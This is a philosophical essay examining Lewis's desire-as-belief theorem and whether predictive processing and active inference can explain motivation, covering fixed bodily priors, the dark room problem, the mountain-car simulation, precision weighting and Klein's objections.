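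### Changing what the agent can learn

*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) separates facts from values. In its model, a world pairs a complete set of ordinary facts with a complete set of truths about what is good. The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of these two parts, so no fact is evidence about value. If the agent learns only ordinary facts, Lewis's contradiction never arises. For example, if the guest learns that the host is serving the drink, V(A) and C(Å) both stay at 1/2. The friend's remark leads to the contradiction only because it mixes fact and value.

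This model solves Lewis's puzzle neatly, but in it no ordinary fact could change the guest's opinion of the drink, not even the fact that it tasted foul. Bradley and List do not claim that fact and value are always independent in this way. Where the two are correlated, they find it unsurprising that learning something is true should change how much a person desires it, and they would drop Lewis's requirement that the desire stay the same.

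Williams also doubts that every proposition is one a rational agent could learn. Bayesians hold that an agent should conditionalize on whatever she learns, but this does not imply that "A or Å" could ever be all she learns. The friend's remark comes close to teaching only that, but a real guest would probably also draw conclusions about why the friend made it.

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, suggested another way to avoid the contradiction, which is to measure desire using causal decision theory. The agent then considers what would happen if A came about, instead of what A would be evidence for. Serving the drink does not make it any better or worse, so when the guest considers what would happen if the host served it, her credence that this would be good stays at 2/3. Its value is also 2/3, so the two sides match again. Williams replies that the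 contradiction returns for some agents, such as one who is already certain how outcomes depend causally on what people do, because for her the two ways of supposing A give the same probabilities.

In a 2007 paper, Ruth Weintraub questioned whether anti-Humeans need the equation. Campbell places her among the critics who think it was never a plausible version of their view. He objects that this reply reassures anti-Humeans but leaves Lewis's argument as a threat to objective ethics, and Weintraub wrote that the argument entails subjectivism. Alex Gregory's book *Desire as Belief* (2021) still defends the general idea that desires are beliefs, holding that to want something is just to have a belief with a certain normative content.

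### From credences to predictions

Predictive processing theorists do not equate wanting a drink with believing that a drink would be good, since the thirsty person predicts that she will drink, not that drinking would be good. The closest equation to their view would be V(A) = C(A), meaning that to want something is to expect it. Lewis's reasoning refutes this even more quickly. The friend's news raises the guest's credence that the host will serve the drink from 1/2 to 2/3, but its value stays at 1/2. More simply, a forecast of rain makes people expect rain without making them want it.

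But a predictive processing theorist need not accept this equation either, because C stands for a rational person's credences, which respond to whatever evidence she gets. A "belief" in the modellers' looser sense need not respond to evidence this way. Neither a stubborn prior nor a distribution over preferred outcomes is a credence function in Lewis's sense. His theorem therefore shows at most that a rational person's credence that something is good cannot function as a desire, and leaves open whether other probability distributions can.

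The assumption of fixed values limits the theorem in another way. Suppose the guest tries the drink and finds it foul. In Lewis's framework, the worlds where it tastes foul had a low value all along, and she has learned that she is in one of them. Like Hume's account of the fruit, this is less convincing for someone who had no view about the taste beforehand. It does not fit the person who comes to care about fasting for its own sake. A day of fasting that her parents never hear about used to be worth nothing to her and is now worth a good deal, so the function v itself has changed.

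If v can change, the contradiction is no longer guaranteed. Suppose the friend's news also raised the value of World 2 from 0 to 1/3. V(A) would then be 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, which matches the guest's credence in Å. Lewis could fairly ignore this possibility, because the news gives her no reason to revise the value of World 2. But years of fasting might well give someone a reason to revise a value.

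Standard decision theory does not specify how v should change. Decision theorists usually require degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability and to follow Bayesian updating, but they require little more of desires than coherence. The research project *Towards a Theory of Rational Desire* objects to this asymmetry. It argues that desires can also be misaligned with the world and so can be criticised on similar grounds. If that is right, learning a value might be more like learning a fact than Lewis's framework suggests, though decision theorists would still have to work out the rule for changing v.

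### What Klein needs from Lewis

Campbell distinguishes two Humean commitments. One is that a rational agent's beliefs do not determine her desires. The other is that rational agents who started with the same priors and have the same evidence can still want different things. Lewis's theorem establishes neither, because it rules out only one equation. It does not rule out Desire by Necessity, which is incompatible with both commitments.

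The Humean commitments do not depend on the theorem either. Someone could agree with Bradley and Stefánsson that the proof is unsound and still observe that two people who know exactly the same things about coffee may differ in whether they want any. Bradley and Stefánsson also point out that a Humean can even accept that rationality requires certain desires to accompany certain beliefs, as long as the desires and beliefs are separate states and people can have one without the other.

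Klein's challenge depends only on a fairly weak version of the contingency of desire. Lewis's slogan that any values can go with any credences covers every possible combination, but Klein needs only some cases in which a person's estimate of what will happen should change while what she seeks should not, or the reverse. The thirsty person in dry country is a case of the first kind, since she should expect to go without water but keep looking for it. Such cases would be a problem for a theory that has only predictions even if every critic of the theorem were right.

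Contingency alone does not refute such a theory, because its defenders can say that people who want different things have different priors. One person predicts that she will drink coffee in the morning, another predicts tea, and each acts accordingly, even though they agree about the price, caffeine and taste of both drinks. A Humean may object that these two people differ in their beliefs, since the theory counts priors as beliefs. Defenders can answer that the two agree about everything people ordinarily call a belief, and that the priors on which they differ play the role of desires.

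Differences between people therefore pose little problem for the theory, since genes or upbringing could have given them different priors that never change afterwards. To challenge the theory, Klein must add that experience changes what a single person seeks, sometimes after one mouthful. The evidence for that claim has to come from observing how people learn.

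## Fixed priors that make an agent act

The simplest answer to Klein is to accept that the predictions behind action stay fixed for life, and to explain as much behaviour as possible with a few of them. On this view, the thirsty person always predicts that her body is well hydrated, and she learns only how to make this true. Junker and colleagues call this the optimistic version of predictive processing, because the agent predicts states that are good for her even when she is not in them.

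### From a dry mouth to a moving arm

The thirsty person's very precise prior of 80 leaves an error of almost 30 points when the signal from her body is 50. No muscle can remove this error directly, but her generative model connects being hydrated with drinking, and drinking with having her hand around a glass. The prediction about her body therefore produces more specific predictions lower in the hierarchy, including how her arm will feel as it reaches for the glass.

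In *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, Wiese (2017) traces these predictions to the spinal cord. Sensors inside the muscles, called spindles, signal how far each muscle is stretched. The spinal cord receives these signals and the brain's predictions, and any mismatch between them excites the neurons that contract the muscle. The knee-jerk reflex uses the same kind of circuit. Once her hand is around the glass, this error is gone. Drinking then removes the error about her hydration that started the process.

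This account has no separate motor command. It resembles William James's view that the idea of a movement's sensory effects is enough to set the movement off. Wiese points out that James's view doesn't explain how people can imagine picking up a glass, or watch someone else do it, while their own hands stay still. Active inference can explain this because an error in the spinal cord triggers the reflex only if its precision is high, so a brain that lowers this precision can represent a movement without making it.

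### Why the senses must count for less

The signals from her muscles also reach her brain, where they are evidence that her hand has not moved. Her brain could keep this evidence from revising the prediction by making either the prediction more precise or the incoming signals less precise, since only their relative precision matters.

On Wiese's account, healthy brains mostly keep a plan to move the arm in place by giving little weight to the prediction error that arises because the arm has not yet moved. The weight must be low above the spinal cord, where the error would otherwise cancel the plan, but high in the spinal cord itself, where the error makes the arm move.

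Wiese argues that this makes action depend on misrepresentation. An estimate of precision represents how noisy a signal is. Just before she reaches, her brain treats the signals from her arm as noisier than they were a second earlier, although they are not. A convex car mirror also misrepresents, by making other cars look further away than they are, but this distortion is only a side effect of the wider view that makes the mirror useful. Wiese thinks the underestimated precision is different because the false estimate is itself what reliably allows her to move.

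Junker and colleagues think the misrepresentation also includes the agent's expectations about her surroundings, which have to be skewed towards places where she would thrive. Wiese is more cautious, and leaves open whether predictions of this kind are false. The prediction that her hand is at the glass comes true once she acts, and if it works like a desire, it is odd to call it false, since someone who wants a cup of tea is not mistaken about whether she has one.

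Some of the evidence comes from a 2003 experiment by Shergill and colleagues. Participants felt a force and tried to reproduce it by pressing with their own finger, and they pressed too hard. When they used a joystick to make a robot press for them, they matched the force well. If the brain gives less weight to touch while a person moves, she has to press harder to be confident that she is pressing hard enough. People with schizophrenia match the force better than others do when pressing with their own finger. Brown and colleagues simulated this by making the agent's prediction more precise instead of lowering the precision of the sensory signal. The simulated agent could still act and judged its own force more accurately, but it also wrongly inferred that something outside was pushing back.

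A rival theory holds that the brain uses a copy of each motor command to predict what the movement will feel like, and that sensations feel weaker when they are predictable. Wiese objects that a touch from the experimenter also feels weaker while the participant is moving, although a copy of the participant's motor commands could not predict that touch. Research on tickling is more mixed. Blakemore and colleagues (1999) found that people's own touch felt more ticklish when a robot delayed or disturbed it, as the rival theory implies. Van Doorn and colleagues (2015) used disturbances that participants did not notice, and these made no difference to how ticklish the touch felt.

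These experiments are good evidence that moving weakens sensation, and some evidence that predictability is not the reason. They are weaker evidence that people could not move without this weakening. They also involve reaches and touches that last a few seconds, so they do not show whether people have lifelong predictions about their hydration.

### Where fixed priors come from

Proponents usually apply the fixed priors to the body's internal state, such as a temperature of about 37°C, steady blood glucose and enough water. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe these predictions as deep-set and innately precise. An animal may expect adequate glucose all through a famine, and this expectation keeps it foraging when recent experience alone would lead it to give up.

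Evolution explains these fixed priors. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, start from the observation that a creature can survive only in a limited range of states, as a fish can survive only in water. Ancestors that tried to stay within their range would have left more descendants than those that adjusted their expectations to whatever was happening to them. It also makes sense that evolution would fix priors about bodily variables, because organisms regulated their own chemistry long before any of them had a complex brain, so the relevant signals were already there. A gene could hardly specify a prior about taps, because each child has to learn what a tap is.

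In 2019, Yon, de Lange and Press compared a brain with such priors to a stubborn scientist. If this scientist predicts a reading of 80 and gets 50, they adjust the apparatus until it reads 80 instead of reconsidering the hypothesis. This would be misconduct in a laboratory, but a brain can regulate body temperature well this way, by continuing to predict 37°C and acting until the body reaches it.

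Junker and colleagues note that, besides expecting her needs to be met, the agent must expect an environment in which she can meet them. A person lost in dry country, for example, has to keep expecting that there is water somewhere. This second kind of optimism is harder to defend as a fixed prior because it is about the world. If her belief that there was a stream in the next valley were fixed, she could never learn that the valley was dry. She will search better the more her optimism concerns her body rather than geography.

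### A car that expects to reach the top of a hill

Friston and colleagues showed in simulations that firm priors can produce purposeful movement without any representation of reward. Their first agent expected to travel along a Lorenz attractor, a looping path that never exactly repeats, and this expectation had a precision of e¹⁶, or nearly nine million. Anything left alone in its environment came to rest, but the agent moved itself around the path even when an outside force pushed it. With action switched off, it stayed near its resting point.

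The main example is the mountain-car problem, a standard test in reinforcement learning. A car must park near the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to carry it straight up. It must first move away from the goal, backing up the opposite slope to gain momentum.

The experimenters first chose a parking place for the car. They then added forces to the simulated landscape and adjusted them until a car with no driver would drift there from anywhere, backing up the opposite slope first where necessary. Next they put an untrained agent in the car for 16 trials, during which it could not act. On each trial they pushed the car away at random, and the agent sensed its position and speed as the forces carried it back. The agent learned roughly how those forces worked, and so came to expect to arrive at the parking place.

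Finally, they removed the added forces, switched action on and switched further learning off. The car's motion on the ordinary landscape now kept differing from what the agent expected, and the agent used the engine to remove the errors. The car backed up the far slope, gathered speed, climbed to the parking place and kept applying a little force to avoid sliding down. It did the same in a simulated wind. Because the agent expected no wind, it countered the wind without perceiving it, a small example of how a very firm prior limits what an agent knows.

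As the experimenters lowered the precision of what the agent had learned, the car first became cautious, rocking back and forth until it had more than enough speed. With less precision it kept rocking at the bottom of the valley, and eventually it stopped acting and moved only under gravity. Friston and colleagues compare this last stage to the poverty of movement in Parkinson's disease, and suggest that dopamine may encode precision rather than the reward prediction errors that most theories propose.

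The car's goal came from the experimenters, who built it into the landscape, and the agent learned it as a fact about how cars move. As Friston and colleagues put it, "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent." If the forces had carried the car to some other spot, the same training would presumably have produced an agent that parked there. Friston and colleagues accept something close to this when they write that "rewards are just sensory states that are visited frequently". They argue that in nature nobody has a desired state in mind, and the only desirable states are those in which a creature of that kind can go on living.

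Evolution could plausibly do for animals what the experimenters did for the car. But the experimenters also switched action and learning on and off at the right moments. If both had been on from the start in the ordinary landscape, an untrained agent might well have learned that cars roll to the bottom of valleys, and then had no reason to leave. If learning had stayed on during the test, each error could have led the agent to revise its expectation as well as to use the engine. The simulation shows that an agent can act on learned expectations once experimenters protect them from revision, but not how an agent could protect or replace them by itself.

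*Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, a later paper on the same problem, omits the guided training. The agent's designers still supply the goal, now through a cost function that specifies how bad each state is, and the agent then finds the parking place almost immediately.

### The dark room

If agents act only to reduce prediction error, an unchanging dark room should be ideal for them. The mathematician David Mumford made a similar observation in 1992, when he compared a cortex that predicted everything correctly to a mind in Nirvana, though he did not mean it as an objection. Thornton, Friston and Clark later discussed the problem in the form of a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher.

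*The Problems with Prediction* (Sims, 2017) distinguishes three objections that are all called the dark room problem. The first is that an agent that reduces surprise should try to avoid all stimulation. The second is that reducing surprise cannot explain exploration and play. The third is that the theory escapes the first two objections only by becoming trivial.

Friston and colleagues answered the first complaint in their 2009 paper. They say that closing one's eyes and staying in a dark room is a nice description of going to bed. It cannot last, because the sleeper will eventually become dehydrated or run short of glucose, and these states are surprising for a creature like her.

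Klein replied in 2018 that hunger in a dark room is not surprising. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone quote his prediction for someone lying there with his eyes shut: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". Predicting hunger does not by itself motivate anyone to eat.

Klein is right that predictions that follow the evidence give an agent no reason to act. Suppose a person's hydration falls from 80 to 70, then 60, then 50. If her forecast falls with it, her error stays at zero and she has no reason to get up. But if she also has a fixed prior at 80, her error relative to that prior grows from 0 to 10, 20 and 30, however well she forecasts her decline. Sun and Firestone accept that a fixed prediction like this gets the agent out of the room. But it does so by giving her two predictions of her hydration, a forecast of 50 and a fixed prediction of 80. Proponents can call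 both of them predictions, but a Humean can easily identify the fixed one as a desire.

Sun and Firestone's own worry, which is behind their comparison with behaviourism, is that such explanations become trivial. Friston had suggested that people leave dark rooms because they do not expect to occupy them. Sun and Firestone suggest that this kind of answer could explain any behaviour. One could equally say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds.

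Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that theorists cannot add predictions at will. Once they have specified an organism's body, its niche and the states it needs to be in to survive, everything else has to follow from its attempt to reduce error over the long term. Van de Cruys and colleagues call their position "controlled optimism" because evidence limits how hopeful an agent can be. For example, a patient who confidently expects a placebo to relieve her pain often feels some relief, and the effect extends to her spinal cord. If she expects too much, she is soon disappointed and becomes less confident in later promises of relief.

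This constraint is reasonable, but the placebo example shows that little human optimism counts as fixed under it. A patient who becomes less confident after a disappointment has revised her prior. Only the bodily predictions at the lowest level are resistant to revision in the required sense.

Sun and Firestone test those bodily predictions by adding to the room whatever the body needs, including a thermostat and a drip with the right balance of electrolytes. A person in this "Homeostatic Room" would satisfy every bodily prior, yet most people would still want to leave. A proponent could add priors about seeing friends or going on hikes, but these do not follow from what a body needs to survive. This seems to me the most damaging point in the exchange. A short list of bodily priors is testable but cannot explain why people would leave, and a list long enough to explain it is no longer constrained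 by the needs of survival, which is what made the shorter list credible.

They also describe predictions that people hope will not come true. Someone going out for the evening predicts that she will drink too much, so she brings less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If predictions fulfil themselves, hers should make her drink more. Proponents can partly answer this by saying that only precise predictions about the position of the body engage the muscles, so predicting a stock-market crash doesn't make someone cause one. That answer is less convincing for the drinker, because she is predicting how her own arm will move later that night. Proponents would have to explain why her prediction isn't precise enough to move her arm when the prediction behind an ordinary sip is.

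In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues offer a different reason to leave the room. An agent that wants to reduce error over a long period should explore now, because what it learns will improve its later predictions. They score plans by expected free energy, which gives credit for the information a plan is likely to bring. This explains simple exploration well without an innate prior about friends or hikes, but they concede that it may not explain the details of riding rollercoasters or reading poetry. Sun and Firestone add the case of a terminally ill patient who takes the trip she has always wanted, even though she has little time left to benefit from better predictions.

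In his unpublished letter of 2020, Klein raised a separate problem: control by error is slow. He imagines opening his front door and seeing an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that the prediction was wrong, the higher levels of his brain must guess again, like a parent offering a fussy toddler one snack after another. With twenty equally likely snacks, the parent needs about ten attempts on average. Such a delay matters when a lion is approaching. A richer error signal would correct the prediction faster, but a signal rich enough to correct it in one step would contain enough information to specify the elephant, so the brain might as well have sent that information in the first place. Klein accepts that error signals work well for some jobs, including the control of movement. But he argues that a theory of motivation must describe a process that is fast enough and uses few enough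 resources for a real brain, and that reproducing the right behaviour in the long run does not show that it does.

In 2018 he had allowed that the free energy principle, the general mathematical theory behind active inference, might avoid the dark room problem. But he thought it could do so only as a highly idealised model, and that the mechanisms that actually motivate real creatures might take many forms.

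### Motivation by unrevisable predictions

Miller Tate (2021), whom Junker and colleagues cite for this approach, bases a general theory of motivation on unrevisable predictions. The theory is meant to explain how a motivating state starts, guides and controls an action.

In Miller Tate's sense, a state starts an action if it helps cause the action and its persistence guarantees that the agent will at least try to perform it. A prediction that is effectively unrevisable meets this condition, because the agent can then reduce the prediction error only by moving. Seeing a ladder does not, since people often see ladders without trying to climb them.

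At lower levels, the prediction that guides and controls a movement divides into two kinds. If a person intends to pick up a coffee cup, her brain predicts very precisely how her arm will feel as it moves, and imprecisely where the cup is and how wide it is. The first kind determines the path of her arm. Because the second kind is imprecise, what she sees can easily correct it, so she can adjust her grip or her aim. This gives proponents a partial answer to Yon and colleagues, who objected that people correct a reach partway through. The brain can give vision its full weight while discounting the signals from the arm, and Wiese adds that it doesn't completely silence even those signals.

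The theory explains how an intention moves the body better than it explains choice. Junker and colleagues give the example of Buridan's donkey, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay. If the donkey predicts eating each bale with equal precision, the theory doesn't determine which one it will eat. A proponent can say that some deeper prior always decides, but then she is inferring the donkey's preferences from its behaviour, and she can't account for agents who act against their strongest desire.

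Calling these predictions unrevisable is also ambiguous. The prediction that a person is well hydrated might last her whole life, whereas the prediction that she is holding a coffee cup arises when she decides to have coffee and should be gone once she has put the cup down. No sensory evidence can overturn the coffee prediction while she is reaching, but something must have installed it and something must remove it. Miller Tate describes what such a prediction does while it persists. That is enough for a theory of how action works, but it doesn't explain how anyone comes to want coffee or stops wanting it.

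### What an agent with fixed priors can learn

A person whose only fixed priors concern her body can still learn a lot about means, places and cues. Besides finding the tap in the corridor, she can learn to carry a bottle, that a gurgle in the pipes means the water is about to run, and that the stream behind the house dries up in August. Each of these lessons changes what she does when her hydration falls below 80.

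She can even appear to change her values. If a drink makes her sick and she has a fixed prior against nausea, she will learn to expect nausea from that drink and avoid it. On this account she has learned only about a means, as with the contaminated tap, though to an observer she has stopped liking the drink. It is an open question how much of what people call learning a value can be redescribed this way, but the approach looks strongest for food and drink.

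A fixed prior may be the correct account of thirst itself. Doctors tell some patients with heart failure to limit what they drink. These patients can understand the reason, believe it and follow the advice, but many are still thirsty. Knowing that water is now bad for them changes what they do about the thirst but doesn't remove it.

Other things people seek do lose their appeal. Suppose someone looks forward to seeing a friend every Friday, but the friend gradually becomes unkind. After enough bad evenings, she no longer wants to go. If a fixed prior that she would see her friend had been driving her, those evenings would not have counted against that prior. She would have predicted that she would be with her friend on Friday, and she was, so the prediction error would have been zero. From this kind of error, an agent can learn that she failed to get what she was seeking, but not that it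 wasn't worth having.

A proponent could say that she really wanted something else, such as warmth or company, and has learned that this friend no longer provides it. This may often be true. But the person who comes to care about fasting for its own sake has not found a better way to bring about anything she predicted before, and her experience still cannot change whatever is fixed at the end of the chain. The same is true of the mountain car, which senses only its position and speed. If the parking place flooded, the car would keep driving there until someone retrained it.

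## Priors that can be revised slowly or only in some contexts

The mountain car could not change its destination because the experimenters switched off its learning before they let it act. But precision comes in degrees, so a prior might be precise enough to drive action today and still change over several months, or it might be precise in one situation and imprecise in another. One kind of state could then both drive action and change with experience, and Klein would be wrong to make proponents choose between fixed and revisable priors.

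Andy Clark defends a view of this sort in "Beyond Desire?" (2020). As Junker and colleagues summarise it, an agent who wants a drink predicts what she would observe if she were already drinking, then acts to remove the resulting error. This prediction is like a belief because it concerns what would follow from her action, and like a desire because it helps cause that action. Clark calls desires "varying forms and time-scales of prediction", and holds that their force depends on their relative precision. According to Kiverstein and colleagues, he thinks the predictions that keep people alive are deeply ingrained and highly precise, but admits these account only for basic needs. He explains the rest by changes in precision as a person's bodily state and surroundings change.

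### Layers that learn at different speeds

In *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015) describe how learned predictions could develop from innate ones. An animal starts with a few reflexes and some set points, such as a level of blood glucose. Eating corrects low glucose only minutes or hours later, so the animal has to learn that "a burger in my mouth" leads to "more glucose in my blood". Once it has learned this, it can work on the error of not eating, which it can correct at once with its hands and jaws.

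More experience adds more layers. If a bell regularly comes before the burger, the animal learns to predict food when it hears the bell. If moving its hand rings the bell, it learns to predict the movement too, and this prediction moves the hand. A person can eventually learn that a restaurant sign begins a long sequence that ends with a meal. All these layers contain predictions, but only the set points at the bottom are innate.

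Pezzulo and colleagues also separate inference from learning. Inference estimates the present state of the world and body from moment to moment. Learning changes the model's parameters over much longer periods, at a rate that depends on precision. A simple rule shows what different rates can achieve. After each observation s, let the estimate m move a fixed fraction α of the way towards it:

new m = m + α · (s − m)

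In the weighted average used for the drought, this fraction shrank as observations accumulated. A constant fraction suits an agent who expects the world to keep changing. Suppose the thirsty person has three predictions, each with a score for how reliably it comes true. All three scores start at 1, and she observes 0.2 on each day of a drought. The rates are illustrative.

| Prediction | α | After 1 day | After 7 days | After 100 days |
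|---|---|---|---|---|
| This stream has water | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| There is water in this region | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| My body is well hydrated | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

She gives up on the stream within days and on the region within months, but she never stops trying to stay hydrated. This is clearly better than a single prior, which had to be either too strong to let her give up on the stream or too weak to keep her seeking water.

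A commenter on the blog post *irrationality as a defense mechanism for reward hacking* concludes that slower layers are more like preferences and faster ones more like beliefs. The post objects that active inference doesn't explain why people are uncertain about their own preferences. The commenter replies that the theory requires agents to be certain only about the states that keep them alive, not about how to reach those states.

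How quickly a prediction can be revised does not by itself make it a desire, though, just as stubbornness did not make Fred's conviction about the rain a desire. The prediction about the region motivates her only because, in her model, finding water there would remove the error about her hydration.

A learned prior can also become too resistant to revision. Rats with a little training in pressing a lever for food stop pressing when the food loses its appeal, for example because they are full, but rats with a great deal of training carry on. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that long training makes the low-level predictions about pressing so precise that higher levels, which track what the animal currently needs, can no longer weaken them. This account of habit is plausible, but it assumes that the higher levels have already registered the food's loss of value, and explains only why the rats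 keep pressing anyway.

### The dieter and the cake

Someone may want cake on Monday, refuse it on Tuesday and accept it again on her birthday, and slow learning cannot explain these changes. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018), in *Hierarchical Active Inference*, explain them by context. In their example, a diner decides whether to have dessert, and whether to take it from the trolley or ask a waiter. Knowing that she is in a restaurant affects how she would get the dessert, while being hungry or on a diet affects whether she should have it.

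Contexts of the second kind form a hierarchy. A hungry diner prefers cake, the thought "I'm on a diet" leads her to prefer an apple, and the thought that today is her birthday may override the diet. In the model, one hierarchy passes goals down to lower levels and another sets how precise each goal is. When the diner infers that she is dieting, her preferences about taste become less precise and her preference for having made a healthy choice becomes more precise.

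A simplified version shows how this could reverse her choice. Give cake 3 points for taste and 0 for health, and an apple 1 point for taste and 2 for health. Her score for each dessert is

score = (precision of taste goal × taste) + (precision of health goal × health)

Suppose that on an ordinary day the precisions are 1 for taste and 0.5 for health. Cake then scores 3 and the apple scores 2. If she chooses between them with the softmax rule, which turns differences between scores into probabilities, she takes the cake about 73 per cent of the time. On a diet, suppose the precisions are 0.4 and 1.2. Cake then scores 1.2, the apple scores 2.8, and she takes the cake only about 17 per cent of the time. On her birthday the original precisions return, and she again takes the cake about 73 per cent of the time.

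The points for taste stay the same throughout. She likes cake as much as ever, as many dieters do, and the change needs no evidence that cake has become worse. This is a strength of the account, but it also means that she has not learned a value. She has moved between priorities she already had, and the numbers 3, 0, 1 and 2 came from somewhere else. If she tries a new dessert and finds it disgusting, changing the weight of taste will not determine how many points she should give it.

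Pezzulo and colleagues say that preferences for outcomes can change while beliefs about how to obtain them stay the same, and vice versa. This fits the Humean view that desires and beliefs can vary independently. They still count preferences as prior beliefs, but they leave open how their scheme maps onto, or replaces, the usual distinction between belief and desire.

### Setting the precision

If the dieter gives taste less weight because she wants to be thinner, her desire explains the choice. Junker and colleagues warn about covertly bringing purposes back in this way. Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole raised a similar problem for attention in 2017. In predictive processing, paying attention to something consists of giving precision to errors about it, and they argued that this cannot explain voluntary attention. A person looking for her keys attends to key-shaped things because she wants her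 keys. *The Many Faces of Attention* adds that attention biased by feelings is also hard to explain, and suggests that attention to one's own thoughts may be too.

In *Predictions, precision, and agentive attention*, Clark rejects the claim that voluntary control needs desires that the theory leaves unexplained. Pezzulo and colleagues describe how control might work without such desires. In their account, the brain infers precision as it infers everything else. It uses hunger, memories and circumstances to estimate which goal the present context favours, and this estimate sets the precision weights. Progress towards a goal then makes success seem more likely, which further raises the precision of the plan. They think this explains why a task can be hard to start and then hard to abandon, even when the reward is small.

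Feelings may contribute to these estimates. Kiverstein and colleagues draw on proposals that bodily arousal tracks how uncertain the agent should expect to be, and that good and bad feelings track how well her current way of acting is reducing error. If a plan keeps failing, she feels bad, loses confidence in it and falls back on old habits.

These proposals answer the objection that a little person in the head must be making the adjustments, because a mechanism can make adjustments without one, as a thermostat does. They are less successful against the objection that a purpose must guide the adjustments, because inference estimates what is probable, not what the dieter should do.

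Suppose she begins with odds of nine to one that she is on a diet, and that she is four times as likely to eat cake if she is not. After two slices, the odds are 9 to 16, which is a probability of 36 per cent. She infers that she is probably not dieting, the weight of taste goes back up, and she has a third slice. Some people do give up diets like this, as the theory predicts. Others respond to two slices by becoming stricter. For them, "I am on a diet" must hold despite the evidence of the cake, which creates the same conflict between driving action and following evidence as the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water", but one level up.

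A defender can reasonably add another prior that protects the diet, perhaps one about being healthy or keeping promises. But the series has to end in priors that do not change in response to evidence about what the dieter actually does. *How preferences enslave attention* argues that active inference gives no easy way to treat attention as a purely sensory and motor process, separate from the agent's preferences and needs, and a Humean can accept this.

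### A simulated agent with three needs

So far, "precision" has referred both to the precision of a goal, which the dieter changes, and to the precision of a signal, which someone changes when listening for a noise in the dark. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* compares changes to signals with changes to preferences in a simulated agent that has to keep itself alive.

The agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, one with food and one with water. It becomes hungrier and thirstier with every step. Drinking puts it under water, where it loses oxygen that it can recover only on land. It dies if any of the three needs reaches its limit. It has to infer how urgent each need is from noisy signals inside its body.

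In the baseline version, each signal shows the right level 65 per cent of the time. In the precision version, the signal for whichever need the agent believes is closest to its limit is right 90 per cent of the time, and the other two are right only 52.5 per cent of the time. In the preference version, the signals are as accurate as in the baseline, but food becomes more attractive the hungrier the agent believes it is, and water becomes more attractive the thirstier it believes it is. A fourth version makes both changes. The experimenters ran all four on eleven layouts of the grid.

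| Version | Average share of the 120 steps survived | Change in distance of the most endangered need from its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.56 | – |
| Precision | 0.83 | +0.01 |
| Preference | 0.67 | +0.05 |
| Both | 0.94 | +0.11 |

The distances are fractions of each need's full range. On these layouts, the preference version's gain in survival and the precision version's small gain in distance were both uncertain. On 72 further layouts, each change improved average survival, and the two together improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Changing preferences raised survival by 0.08 on average. It added 0.19 on the easiest third of the layouts and almost nothing on the hardest third, where the experimenters had expected it to help.

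The precision version changed the signals themselves as well as the agent's trust in them. This makes its results look better than they should, because a person cannot make her senses more accurate just by trusting them. But in a check on six layouts where only the trust changed, survival still rose by 0.33.

The agent was also learning how its internal signals corresponded to levels of need. In a separate run, changing preferences narrowed the range of bodily states the agent visited, so it learned a worse model of its body overall, although its model was slightly better than the baseline agent's for the levels of need it did visit. The precision version showed no comparable loss.

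These results count against treating shifts in precision and shifts in preference as one mechanism. They also support Clark's reply less than the high survival of the precision version might suggest. That agent still had preferences, which stayed fixed, and precision helped it satisfy them. Its rule for directing precision needed no homunculus, but the experimenters wrote the rule to put the need closest to killing the agent first. None of the agents learned a new value, because the experimenters also fixed how hunger makes food attractive.

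### Drought and bad water again

A slow learning rate lets an agent distinguish a passing error from a lasting change, but Klein's example requires it to distinguish "I have not had water" from "water is bad for me". An agent that revises its priors slowly enough to keep expecting water through the drought will learn too slowly from a glass of bad water.

Priors about the body can explain the difference between a drought and bad water, which the learning rate cannot. In a drought, the thirsty person's only error is about her hydration, and drinking would remove it. Bad water adds errors about fever and nausea, so she can learn to avoid that tap just as she could learn to avoid the drink that made her sick. This resembles theories in which animals learn to value whatever reduces a bodily need, and it is the best answer to Klein's example that a theory with only predictions can give.

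The drawback of this answer is that the state which both drives action and changes with experience is a learned means to a fixed end. The layers above the bodily priors learn, but they motivate her only because they lead to states that those priors specify. Clark could reply that nobody has shown that people's ends change in any other way.

Acquired tastes make it harder to believe that these priors are fixed. Most people dislike their first coffee, which a fixed prior against bitterness would explain. Even with that prior, they might learn to tolerate the taste because coffee makes them alert. But some of them later drink decaffeinated coffee because they like the bitterness. Either the prior has changed, or they also had a prior in favour of bitterness all along, and it would be strange for both to have evolved.

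### Values with no set point in the body

Many things that people care about have no set point. Kiverstein and colleagues mention thrill-seekers, who risk the states that bodily priors are supposed to protect. Allen and Tsakiris used the term "first priors" for predictions about the conditions that a body must maintain to survive. Kiverstein and colleagues extend it to the habits and skills that a person develops over her life. On this view, her morning coffee and her work can have the same priority in her brain as her body temperature, because they are part of who she is.

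This fits the person who came to care about fasting for its own sake, because after enough years fasting is part of how she lives.

It is less clear how a habit becomes a first prior. If regular repetition is enough, someone who has stood on a crowded train every morning for ten years should value the crowded train, yet she would give it up tomorrow, even though she expects it with great confidence. Kiverstein and colleagues could answer that the train feels bad and fasting feels good. But they explain these feelings as responses to how well things are going relative to first priors, so the feelings cannot also determine which habits become first priors, unless they are responses to older priors. Older priors about the body would count against fasting.

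Giving up a habit raises the same difficulty. Kiverstein and colleagues say that people can change their habits, such as drinking coffee. On their account, though, a morning without coffee produces a prediction error, and the natural way to correct it is to drink some. They give no rule for when such an error should weaken the habit instead. Their aim was to explain why some possibilities attract a person and others do not, and they go further than Clark on that question. They ask what prevents a prediction from gaining precision but still failing to motivate her, and answer that the outcome has to matter to her.

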